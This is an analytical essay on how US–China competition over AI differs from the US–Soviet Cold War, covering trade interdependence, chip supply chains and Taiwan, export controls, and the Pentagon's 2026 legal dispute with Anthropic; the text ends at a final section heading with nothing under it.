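# How US–China competition over AI differs from the US–Soviet Cold War

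## What the Cold War comparison assumes

Politicians, executives and journalists in the United States often describe the competition with China over artificial intelligence (AI) as a new Cold War. The original Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted from the years after the Second World War until the Soviet collapse in 1991 and never became a direct war. The comparison implies that the United States should deny its rival technology, keep its allies aligned, deter attack and stop the most dangerous weapons from spreading. Whether those policies suit AI depends on how alike the competition with China is to the Cold War, and the rivalries appear to differ in five ways. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other. Private companies build the leading AI systems. Many developers, above all in China, publish open-weight models, whose trained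 parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. Few countries have sided exclusively with either the United States or China. And AI is a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy as well as in war.

### The rivalry with the Soviet Union

*The Real Origins of the US-China Cold War* (Edel and Brands) describes the Cold War as a four-decade rivalry over power, influence and the shape of the international order. In Europe, two alliances faced each other. NATO joined the United States to Western Europe, while the Warsaw Pact was a military alliance of eight communist states under Soviet leadership (Yee 2021, *The U.S. and China Are Not In a "New Cold War"*). The American strategy of containment aimed to stop Soviet power and communism from spreading, partly by economic means. Washington used export controls, which are government rules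 that ban the sale of listed goods or technologies abroad or require a licence for it. It coordinated its controls against the Soviet bloc with its allies through a committee called CoCom.

Many strong states have competed without producing anything like the Cold War. In *There Will Not Be a New Cold War*, Christensen (2021) identifies three elements that set the Cold War apart, and finds all three missing between the United States and China. The first was "a global ideological struggle for the hearts and minds of third parties". The second was starkly separated economic blocs, groups of states tied to one great power by alliance and trade and largely closed to the other. The third was opposing alliance systems led by the superpowers, which fought proxy wars in Korea and Vietnam and brought on nuclear crises over Berlin and Cuba.

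Christensen, a political scientist who once helped run China policy at the State Department, focuses mostly on how these three elements combine. If China led an economically independent bloc of states that shared its ideology, the rivalry would move from the seas of East Asia to the land borders between the two camps, as happened at the 38th parallel in Korea. China could arm and train friendly forces in regions beyond its own military's reach, and each side in the local fighting would have a nuclear power behind it. He argues that the Cold War would have been much less violent and dangerous if any one of the three elements had been missing.

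The balance of power would be a more obvious basis for comparison, but Christensen explains in *No New Cold War* (2020), a longer version of the argument, why he doesn't use it. Michael Beckley compares China with a much stronger United States and sees a single superpower. Øystein Tunsjø compares China with the far weaker states in third and fourth place and sees two superpowers, as in the Cold War. Christensen thinks both have a point, so he cannot use the balance of power to judge whether the present resembles the Cold War.

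Christensen's evidence is strongest on ideology and alliances. Xi Jinping told a gathering of foreign political parties in December 2017 that China does not export its model, and China's only formal ally is North Korea. Christensen's argument about economic blocs has held up less well. He first presented it in June 2019, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and he later softened it. In 2020 he wrote that the world "cannot be" divided into separate blocs, and in 2021 that it "cannot easily be". He also made an exception for fifth-generation (5G) telecommunications and AI, where he wrote that competition could well look like a zero-sum cold war for a long time. But he doubted that a fight over a few technologies would split the world economy, since the United States had struggled to persuade even Britain and Germany not to buy equipment from the Chinese firm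 Huawei.

The contrast between today's loose alignments and the two sealed blocs of the Cold War assumes a division that never quite existed. China began the Cold War as a communist partner of Moscow and spent the second half as a tacit ally of the United States. Smaller states also pulled the superpowers into quarrels they had not chosen. Brands and Gaddis recall in *The New Cold War* that East Germany's leader pushed the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev into the Berlin crises, and that Egypt and Cuba helped wreck the détente of the 1970s. Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America declared themselves neutral and bargained with both camps.

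### The weapons programme and the bomb

Writers on AI tend to have two other things in mind, which Christensen leaves in the background. One is a weapons programme that a government orders, pays for and keeps secret, like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives the proposal as an example of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States.

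The Cold War comparison also borrows from nuclear weapons, drawing more on the ideas that developed around them than on the history of the weapons programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several adaptations of these ideas. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Other researchers treat compute as the equivalent of enriched uranium. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres.

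The phrase "AI Cold War" compares the US–China rivalry to the US–Soviet one, and AI to nuclear weapons. One comparison could hold even if the other doesn't. China might turn out to be a rival like the Soviet Union, for example, even if AI has little in common with nuclear weapons.

### How the phrase spread

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the term "AI Cold War" to an October 2018 *Wired* article, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". Its writers, Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, referred to an earlier essay on the dangers of AI by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and reported that talk of a new cold war arms race had filled the American media by that summer. Objections are at least as old as the term. A month before the *Wired* article, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security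 (CNAS), likened AI to the combustion engine or electricity.

He and Heeks searched two academic databases for "AI cold war", dropped works that were unrelated to international relations or dealt with other rivalries, such as that between Russia and the West, and kept 62 publications that had appeared by 2024. They added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, which they selected by hand because too many use the term for a systematic search. This method is suited to mapping the arguments, but it cannot show how common each one is. The search would also miss work on the same rivalry that never uses the phrase.

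According to He and Heeks, the terms "cold war" and "arms race", unlike "AI competition", present AI as a matter of national security and the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. They also bring in military ideas and imagery. Some writers think this is warranted. They point out that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that digital tools are harder to confine to one territory than missiles are, and that their future uses are not all known. Both armed forces are also investing in AI. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI sought "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and China's People's Liberation Army has been moving towards what it calls intelligentized warfare. Some writers also see an ideological stake, because AI is used for surveillance and so might strengthen authoritarian governments against democracies.

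Critics reply, first, that the phrase exaggerates the threat. One article in the review counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. Americans have made this mistake before, when exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength led officials to plan around a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. The history is stronger evidence than the count, which predates the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek that performed about as well as some leading American ones.

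A second complaint is that the comparison benefits technology companies, which can use the fear of China to resist regulation and ask for public money. Critics often point to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) is a recent statement of this view. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, provides new evidence for it, reporting that Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In China, by contrast, the central government raises the alarm to mobilise local officials and firms, according to the scholar Jinghan Zeng. These motives are a reason to distrust some of the people who use the comparison, but they do not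 show that it is wrong, because the danger may be real even if lobbyists profit from it.

He and Heeks also report worries about the effects of using this language. It may encourage each side to militarise in response to the other, and it has made life harder for researchers, especially Chinese-American scientists who came under suspicion during the FBI's "China Initiative". It may also undermine the chances of agreement on AI safety. Beijing officially rejects the term and complains of a "cold war mentality" in Washington. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that American policymakers had also resisted the label, but argued that Cold War assumptions were still guiding policy.

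The "AI Cold War" label was still in use in July 2026, when Combs (2026) published *Are the US and China entering an AI Cold War?* By November, Liu and Widder (2026) reported in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that Donald Trump and Xi were about to continue a dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen. Such talks are weak evidence against a cold war, because American and Soviet leaders also met often and signed many arms treaties.

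### The case for a new cold war

Brands and Gaddis, among the most careful defenders of the comparison, answer "yes and no" to the question of whether a new cold war has begun. They consider it beyond debate that the United States and China have entered a cold war in the lower-case sense, a long rivalry between great powers of a kind "as old as history itself". But they distinguish this from *the* Cold War, which had its own adversaries and issues. They still see parallels between the two, including growing bipolarity and a sharpening divide between autocracies and democracies.

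Most of Christensen's objections do not defeat their case, because it does not depend on sealed blocs or on China exporting an ideology. They look to the past for guidance on how a dangerous rivalry stayed short of war. They think nuclear weapons helped, because only those weapons put lives in Washington and Moscow at risk at the same time. China's smaller arsenal does not weaken the parallel, since Khrushchev deterred an American invasion of Cuba in 1962 despite a nine-to-one disadvantage in warheads. Containment worked because it was simple in conception and flexible in use, and because it left time for the Soviet system's contradictions to become apparent. The argument's weakness is its breadth. If cold wars are as old as history, calling this one a cold war does very little to help a government decide whether to stop selling chips.

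Events since 2021 have somewhat strengthened the case for the comparison. Christensen wrote that year that China and Russia fell short of a true alliance, but in 2022 they declared a "no-limits" partnership. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the “New Cold War” Forget the “First Cold War”* notes that the former Reagan official Elliott Abrams has since cited that partnership in the argument for a new Cold War.

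Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, goes further and writes of "Cold War II". He likens the American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect. His example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at breaking into software. If China fears such a tool, it might act before the tool can be used, most likely by moving against Taiwan. Ferguson wants détente, with an arms control agreement on AI and joint efforts to keep models this powerful from spreading.

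The history he recounts doesn't fit that proposal well. He concedes that Moscow would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces, yet he expects Beijing to want limits because it is behind. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

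Ferguson has since tried another comparison. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he, Schmidt and Lisa Klaassen described two "AI empires" that make other countries dependent on them even without building alliances.

### When a difference matters

The Cold War comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including the Cold War arms race. Her central finding is that writers use the analogy in several ways that do not require the cases to be closely alike. They take from it a vocabulary for deterrence and stability. They use it to make bold proposals thinkable, since statesmen once seriously discussed putting atomic energy under an international body. They also use it to warn of what will fail. Many researchers have asked whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy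 Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and most have stressed that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, a useful lesson that comes from the difference between the cases.

This calls for some caution because Hatz included only works that used the nuclear past to recommend something for AI, and writers who saw no value in doing so would rarely have qualified. She also limits her own defence by acknowledging that copying a policy from one domain to another does require close similarity.

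A difference between the two rivalries is a disanalogy for a particular Cold War lesson only if that lesson relied on the thing that has changed. For example, China's extensive trade with the United States affects whether an embargo would work, but it does not reduce the threat from Chinese warheads.

For an embargo to work, the rival must be unable to easily make the goods or buy them elsewhere, and the country imposing it must be able to do without the trade. Interdependence, where each side would bear serious costs if trade or supply stopped, puts the second condition in doubt. Deterrence, which has little to do with trade, requires each side to judge roughly what the other can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments could both enter a crisis expecting to win. Non-proliferation relied on controlling scarce physical material.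 Controlling chips can partly substitute for this, but Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, find no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's parameters, which can undermine controls on hardware.

Alliance discipline requires the most from other governments, which must give up business with the rival for a common defence. Christensen doubts that America's allies would do so in every sector, because most of them do not regard China as a threat to their survival and several of the most important trade more with China than with the United States. He thinks they might accept restrictions on a short list of technologies clearly linked to national security. Advanced AI chips could well belong on that list.

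## Trade, chips and Taiwan

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in the last years of the Cold War. In 1985 American firms sold the Soviet Union $2.4 billion of goods and bought $0.4 billion, about $2.8 billion in total, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Trade in Goods with USSR*. By 1989 the total had reached $5.0 billion. US goods trade with China was about $415 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026). That is almost 150 times the 1985 total, but prices have risen since then and the United States trades far more with everyone. Dividing each figure by all US goods trade in the same year removes both effects. The figures for all US goods trade in the 1980s come from the Bureau's *U.S. Trade in Goods*.

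The Soviet Union accounted for 0.51% of American trade in 1985 ($2.83 billion of $555.3 billion). China accounted for 7.4% in 2025 ($414.6 billion of $5,594.4 billion), about 15 times the Soviet share in 1985. China's 2025 share was about 12 times the Soviet share in 1989 and about 26 times the share in 1987, when Soviet trade dipped to 0.29% of the American total.

| US goods trade, $ billion | Exports | Imports | Both | All US goods trade | Share |
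|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1985 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 555.3 | 0.51% |
| Soviet Union, 1989 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 837.0 | 0.60% |
| China, 2024 | 143.3 | 440.3 | 583.6 | 5,326.9 | 11.0% |
| China, 2025 | 106.0 | 308.7 | 414.6 | 5,594.4 | 7.4% |

The Soviet series begins in 1985, after sanctions had cut into the trade, so it misses the peak. The CIA's *USSR*, a 1985 note on Soviet foreign trade, puts American sales to the Soviet Union at $3.8 billion in 1979. Those sales alone were just under 1% of all US goods trade that year, still a small fraction of China's share today.

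China's share of American trade is much larger than the Soviet Union's was, especially for imports. In 1985 the Soviet Union bought 1.1% of American exports and supplied 0.12% of American imports. In 2025 China bought 4.9% and supplied 9.0%. A president who cut off trade with the Soviet Union had to worry about farmers losing sales of the grain it needed, but not about supplies, since American shops and factories needed almost nothing from the Soviets.

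Trade shares measure only spending, so they can understate a country's dependence on goods that are cheap but very hard to replace. Making advanced chips requires a long series of such goods.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips that train leading AI models. They use design software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers.

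TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make its finest circuits, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. A laser strikes droplets of molten tin, the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and German mirrors focus that light into a pattern on the wafer. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source, which is one reason American export law can apply to these Dutch machines.

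South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, also Taiwanese, then build the finished chips into servers for American data centres.

Common estimates put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%, though the figure depends on how "advanced" is defined. Samsung and Intel are its only close competitors. The AI boom has made American reliance on Taiwan much more visible in trade figures. US imports from Taiwan rose from $87.8 billion in 2023 to $116.3 billion in 2024 and $201.4 billion in 2025. Imports in the Census Bureau's "advanced technology products" category more than doubled, from $79.0 billion in 2024 to $163.0 billion in 2025. In December 2025, the United States imported more from Taiwan ($24.7 billion) than from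 China ($21.1 billion) for the first time in decades, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026).

TSMC is also building in Arizona, where it has promised to invest $165 billion. Its first plant there began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips from the site. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then. TSMC began using its newest process, which it calls 2-nanometre, in Taiwan, while the Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips. Arizona therefore gave the United States some protection against the loss of Taiwan, but only for an older generation of chips and for part of the manufacturing.

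### Why the Soviet rivalry had no Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells the island weapons but leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. The AI industry's most valuable factories are therefore in the place the two powers are most likely to fight over.

West Berlin is the nearest Cold War parallel to Taiwan, since both were exposed, disputed and close to the rival's forces. But West Berlin's factories made nothing that the United States or the Soviet Union could not get elsewhere. Persian Gulf oil was far more important to the West, but many countries produced oil, and the Soviet Union exported its own. The Soviet economy also did not rely on any single foreign factory. According to the CIA, about 65% of its imported machinery and equipment came from communist allies. The agency judged that Eastern European goods were often worse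 than Western ones but in many cases at least as good as Soviet ones.

Many people in Taiwan call their chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that a war would stop TSMC's plants and that China, which also buys Taiwanese chips, would suffer along with everyone else. An invader could not expect to seize the plants in working order, because they need a constant supply of parts, chemicals and technical help from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

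The long peace in the Taiwan Strait is poor evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading. China had already gone almost four decades without invading when TSMC was founded in 1987, and the difficulty of landing an army across the strait and the risk of fighting the United States would be enough to explain its restraint. The chip industry also deters China only to the extent that China would lose from a shutdown of the plants, and American export controls have been reducing that loss. TSMC stopped making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late 2024, so China would lose less if the plants stopped running. It would still lose many simpler chips and much of its sea trade, so a war would still do severe damage to its economy. But in AI, the United States would now lose more than China.

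That imbalance supports the opposite claim, that dependence on Taiwan raises the stakes. The more American AI companies rely on the island, the more reason the United States has to defend it, and the more Beijing could hope to gain from a blockade that stopped shipments without destroying anything. Ferguson fears, for similar reasons, that an American lead in AI might push China to move against Taiwan.

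Writers who hold this view often cite 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil and Japan went to war within months. The comparison fits in that Japan depended on a supply it expected to lose for good. But Japan hoped to gain oil by capturing fields in the Dutch East Indies, while China could not expect to run TSMC's plants alone. An attack on Taiwan might therefore deny chips to the United States without securing them for China.

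On balance, the evidence that Taiwan's chip industry raises the stakes of a conflict is stronger than the evidence that it deters one. Making more chips in Arizona would lower the stakes, but many Taiwanese worry that it would also weaken the American interest in protecting them.

### The standoff of 2025 and 2026

The United States began seriously restricting China's access to this supply chain in October 2022, when the Biden administration banned sales of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market. Officials banned those too a year later, and Nvidia designed an even slower chip, the H20. In December 2024 the administration extended the controls to fast memory and more equipment. Within a day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minor metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States.

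The second Trump administration started with tariffs. In April 2025, US tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods rose to 125%. As the rates climbed, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in the powerful magnets in car motors, missiles and factory robots. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. The United States also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that month.

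Magnets ran short within weeks, and Ford had to halt production at a Chicago plant. The two governments agreed in May to cut the tariffs, then accused each other of breaking the deal, and Washington blocked sales of chip-design software to China. In the summer, China approved more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software ban and allowed sales of the H20 to resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the return of the H20 to the agreement on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American chips, so the magnet agreement may not fully explain the decision.

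In the autumn the two countries again escalated and then agreed to a truce. In late September the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China said it would require licences to export more rare earths, and also foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese material. Washington had long claimed a similar power over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, but at the end of the month he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the blacklist extension and the new Chinese licensing rules for a year. China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

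Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The results of the first two meetings included a Board of Trade, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The $30 billion is about 7% of the previous year's goods trade. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, and planned a working group on agriculture. The Shenzhen meeting produced no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

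Chips remained the hardest subject. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new curbs covering chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing blamed the curbs on divisions inside the administration and so had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump himself.

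China could then have retaliated easily by letting its suspension of the metals ban lapse on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A scholar at a Chinese trade institute called the decision a sign of "continued goodwill" in the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The same article reports that the ban on sales to the American military stayed in force. The extension lasts only two months and ends 17 days after the truce does, so Beijing can see whether Trump renews the truce before deciding whether to bring back the ban.

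Since early 2025, each government has found a measure that hurt the other and has had to give up part of it to get relief. The United States risked a shortage of magnets when it restricted chips and software, and China risked tariffs and tighter technology controls when it restricted magnets. Neither abandoned its main position. The United States kept the best Nvidia chips off the Chinese market, and China kept its April 2025 licensing rules in place after the deal in South Korea.

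Both countries are also trying to become less dependent on each other. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, in July 2025. Chinese regulators discouraged firms from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed its export, partly to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. If either effort succeeds, that government will be freer to cut off exports to the other country.

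### The fall in trade with China

US–China goods trade fell by 29% in 2025, from $583.6 billion to $414.6 billion, and China's share of American trade dropped from 11.0% to 7.4%. Someone who thinks a new Cold War has begun could fairly argue that the two countries' interdependence dates from friendlier years and will soon be gone. If China's share shrank by the same proportion every year, it would reach the Soviet Union's 1989 share in six or seven more years.

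But 2025 is a bad year to judge a trend by, because for a few weeks tariffs were high enough to stop much of the trade. The share had hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Some of the lost trade also shifted to other countries. The American goods deficit with Vietnam widened by 44% in 2025, to $178 billion, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described trade as diverted away from China. Many Vietnamese factories assemble Chinese parts, so some of the American dependence on China remains but is counted as trade with Vietnam. Customs data do not measure how much, because they record only where a product was last substantially made.

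The deficit with Taiwan doubled in the same year, to $147 billion. The increase came more from AI spending than from any shift away from Chinese suppliers, and it moved American dependence to Taiwan, which China threatens.

American sales of advanced technology to China rose slightly, from $42.9 billion to $44.6 billion, while total exports to China fell by 26%. The Census Bureau warns that its figures for advanced technology exports are too high because it has to hide some details of aircraft sales, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign of a sharp drop. The rare-earth shortage came midway through the year in which trade fell by 29%, which suggests that total trade can shrink a great deal before either country becomes safe from the other's controls.

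### Grain, gas and CoCom

The Soviet bloc was less isolated than its low trade with the United States suggests. According to the CIA's *Soviet-Western Economic Ties*, an undated note that uses 1979 figures, non-communist countries accounted for almost 45% of Soviet trade that year, up from less than 35% in 1970. The Soviet Union bought grain, steel pipe and machinery and paid largely with oil and gas. The CIA also saw some Western dependence. The West German firm Mannesmann had built a large plant specifically for Soviet pipe orders, and Soviet energy met 6 to 7% of Western Europe's needs. Yet the Soviet Union accounted for only about 2% of all Western trade, and the CIA concluded that it "would suffer far more" than the West if trade broke down.

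President Carter tested that conclusion after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. His January 1980 order stopped most grain sales above the amount the United States had promised under an earlier agreement. It also covered phosphates, high technology and goods for the Moscow Olympics (Kornis, Guthrie and colleagues, 1980, *22d Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee*). The sanctions helped China. In the same quarter, the United States began charging its normal, lower tariffs on Chinese goods, and China overtook the Soviet Union as the largest US trading partner in the communist world.

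The grain embargo failed because the Soviet Union could buy grain from other countries. Argentina sold it much of what it needed, American farmers complained, and President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. By the 1984–85 season, Soviet purchases of American grain had reached a record 22.7 million tonnes. The break in machinery sales lasted longer, with the American share of Soviet machinery orders falling from 20% in 1978 to 1% in 1983.

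Reagan had more trouble over a gas pipeline from Siberia. Western European governments wanted it, and their firms had contracts to supply equipment for it. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from taking part, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign firms that used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts. Reagan withdrew the ban that November, and the Soviet Union completed the line with Western turbines, compressors and pipe.

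CoCom could not settle such quarrels because it worked by unanimous consent and had no power to punish a member. Its members readily agreed to restrict weapons but argued about goods with civilian uses. Companies also evaded the controls. In the 1980s a Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. The CIA estimated that Moscow had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it illegally, on Western tools for making and testing semiconductors.

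This history weakens the claim that the Cold War economies were sealed off from each other, but they were not interdependent in the way that the American and Chinese economies are. The Soviet Union could not respond to the grain embargo with a measure that would shut an American car factory. Its chromium, platinum and palladium were important to Western industry, but the CIA thought the Soviet Union was far from having a monopoly on them.

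The chip controls have one advantage over the grain embargo. The Soviet Union could buy grain from Argentina instead, but only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The Netherlands and Japan also agreed in 2023 to restrict some older equipment, under the same kind of American pressure that Western Europe had defied in 1982. As under CoCom, the allies' cooperation has had limits. ASML went on selling China the machines that the rules still allowed, and those sales brought in more than a third of its revenue in 2024.

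## Private developers and whether AI is a weapon

Export controls let governments decide who may buy advanced chips, but companies mostly decide what to build with them. The US government commissioned, paid for and owned the atomic bomb, but it has done none of these things for the leading AI models, which makes it harder to treat the models as weapons under state command.

### The Manhattan Project and the AI companies

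The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 solely to build atomic bombs for the US government. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres, which is equivalent to spending the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project about every three weeks.

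The American economy was far smaller in 1945, so the gap narrows when each figure is measured as a share of national output. The whole Manhattan Project cost just under 1% of one year's output, while the four companies plan to spend about 2% in 2026. Not all of that is for AI, because their data centres also run online shops and office software, but private companies are probably still spending more on AI, relative to the economy, than the Army spent on the bomb.

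The companies that train the models also raise money from investors and sell to the public. Anthropic, for example, raised $30 billion in February 2026 and sells subscriptions to its model, Claude. American developers usually keep their trained parameters secret, but rivals can study how a model behaves by using it. Soviet physicists had no comparable access to American nuclear weapons.

China's leading developers are mostly private too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for AI out of their shopping, gaming and advertising businesses. The Chinese government guides them more closely than the US government guides American firms. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 the government set up its third chip investment fund, worth about $48 billion. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before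 offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public, and the rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". The government can also stop a private company abruptly, as it did in 2020 when it halted the stock market listing of the payments firm Ant Group. But not every successful developer was chosen by the government in advance. DeepSeek was not among the companies it had named to its "national team" for AI.

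### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that does not build AI has to buy it, and the seller may refuse its terms. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

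In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he might declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

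Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, while Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

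The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for "vital AI technology" in wartime.

Anthropic did better in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken procurement law. The evidence for this was strong. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Soon after blacklisting Anthropic, it had told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and it was still discussing collaboration on Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier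 but objected to the wider punishment.

The Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work they considered authorised, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the earlier hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the seller were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had concluded that unpredictability did not justify the label, since every developer's models share it.

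On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

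The dispute is evidence that AI companies are independent, because Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and in February 2026 it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion. A missile maker, whose main customer was the military, could not have refused so easily. A Chinese developer also could not expect a court to rule against the military.

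But the government could threaten far more than the contract. Many of Anthropic's customers and suppliers also work for the Pentagon, and Hegseth's first order would have made them choose between the two. Government lawyers later narrowed the order, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company's refusal does little to restrain the government if its competitors accept the same terms.

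Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why contractors should have had to stop using Claude for unrelated work. So far the government has been able to exclude and damage an AI company, but it has not forced one to supply a model on its terms.

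### Cold War contractors

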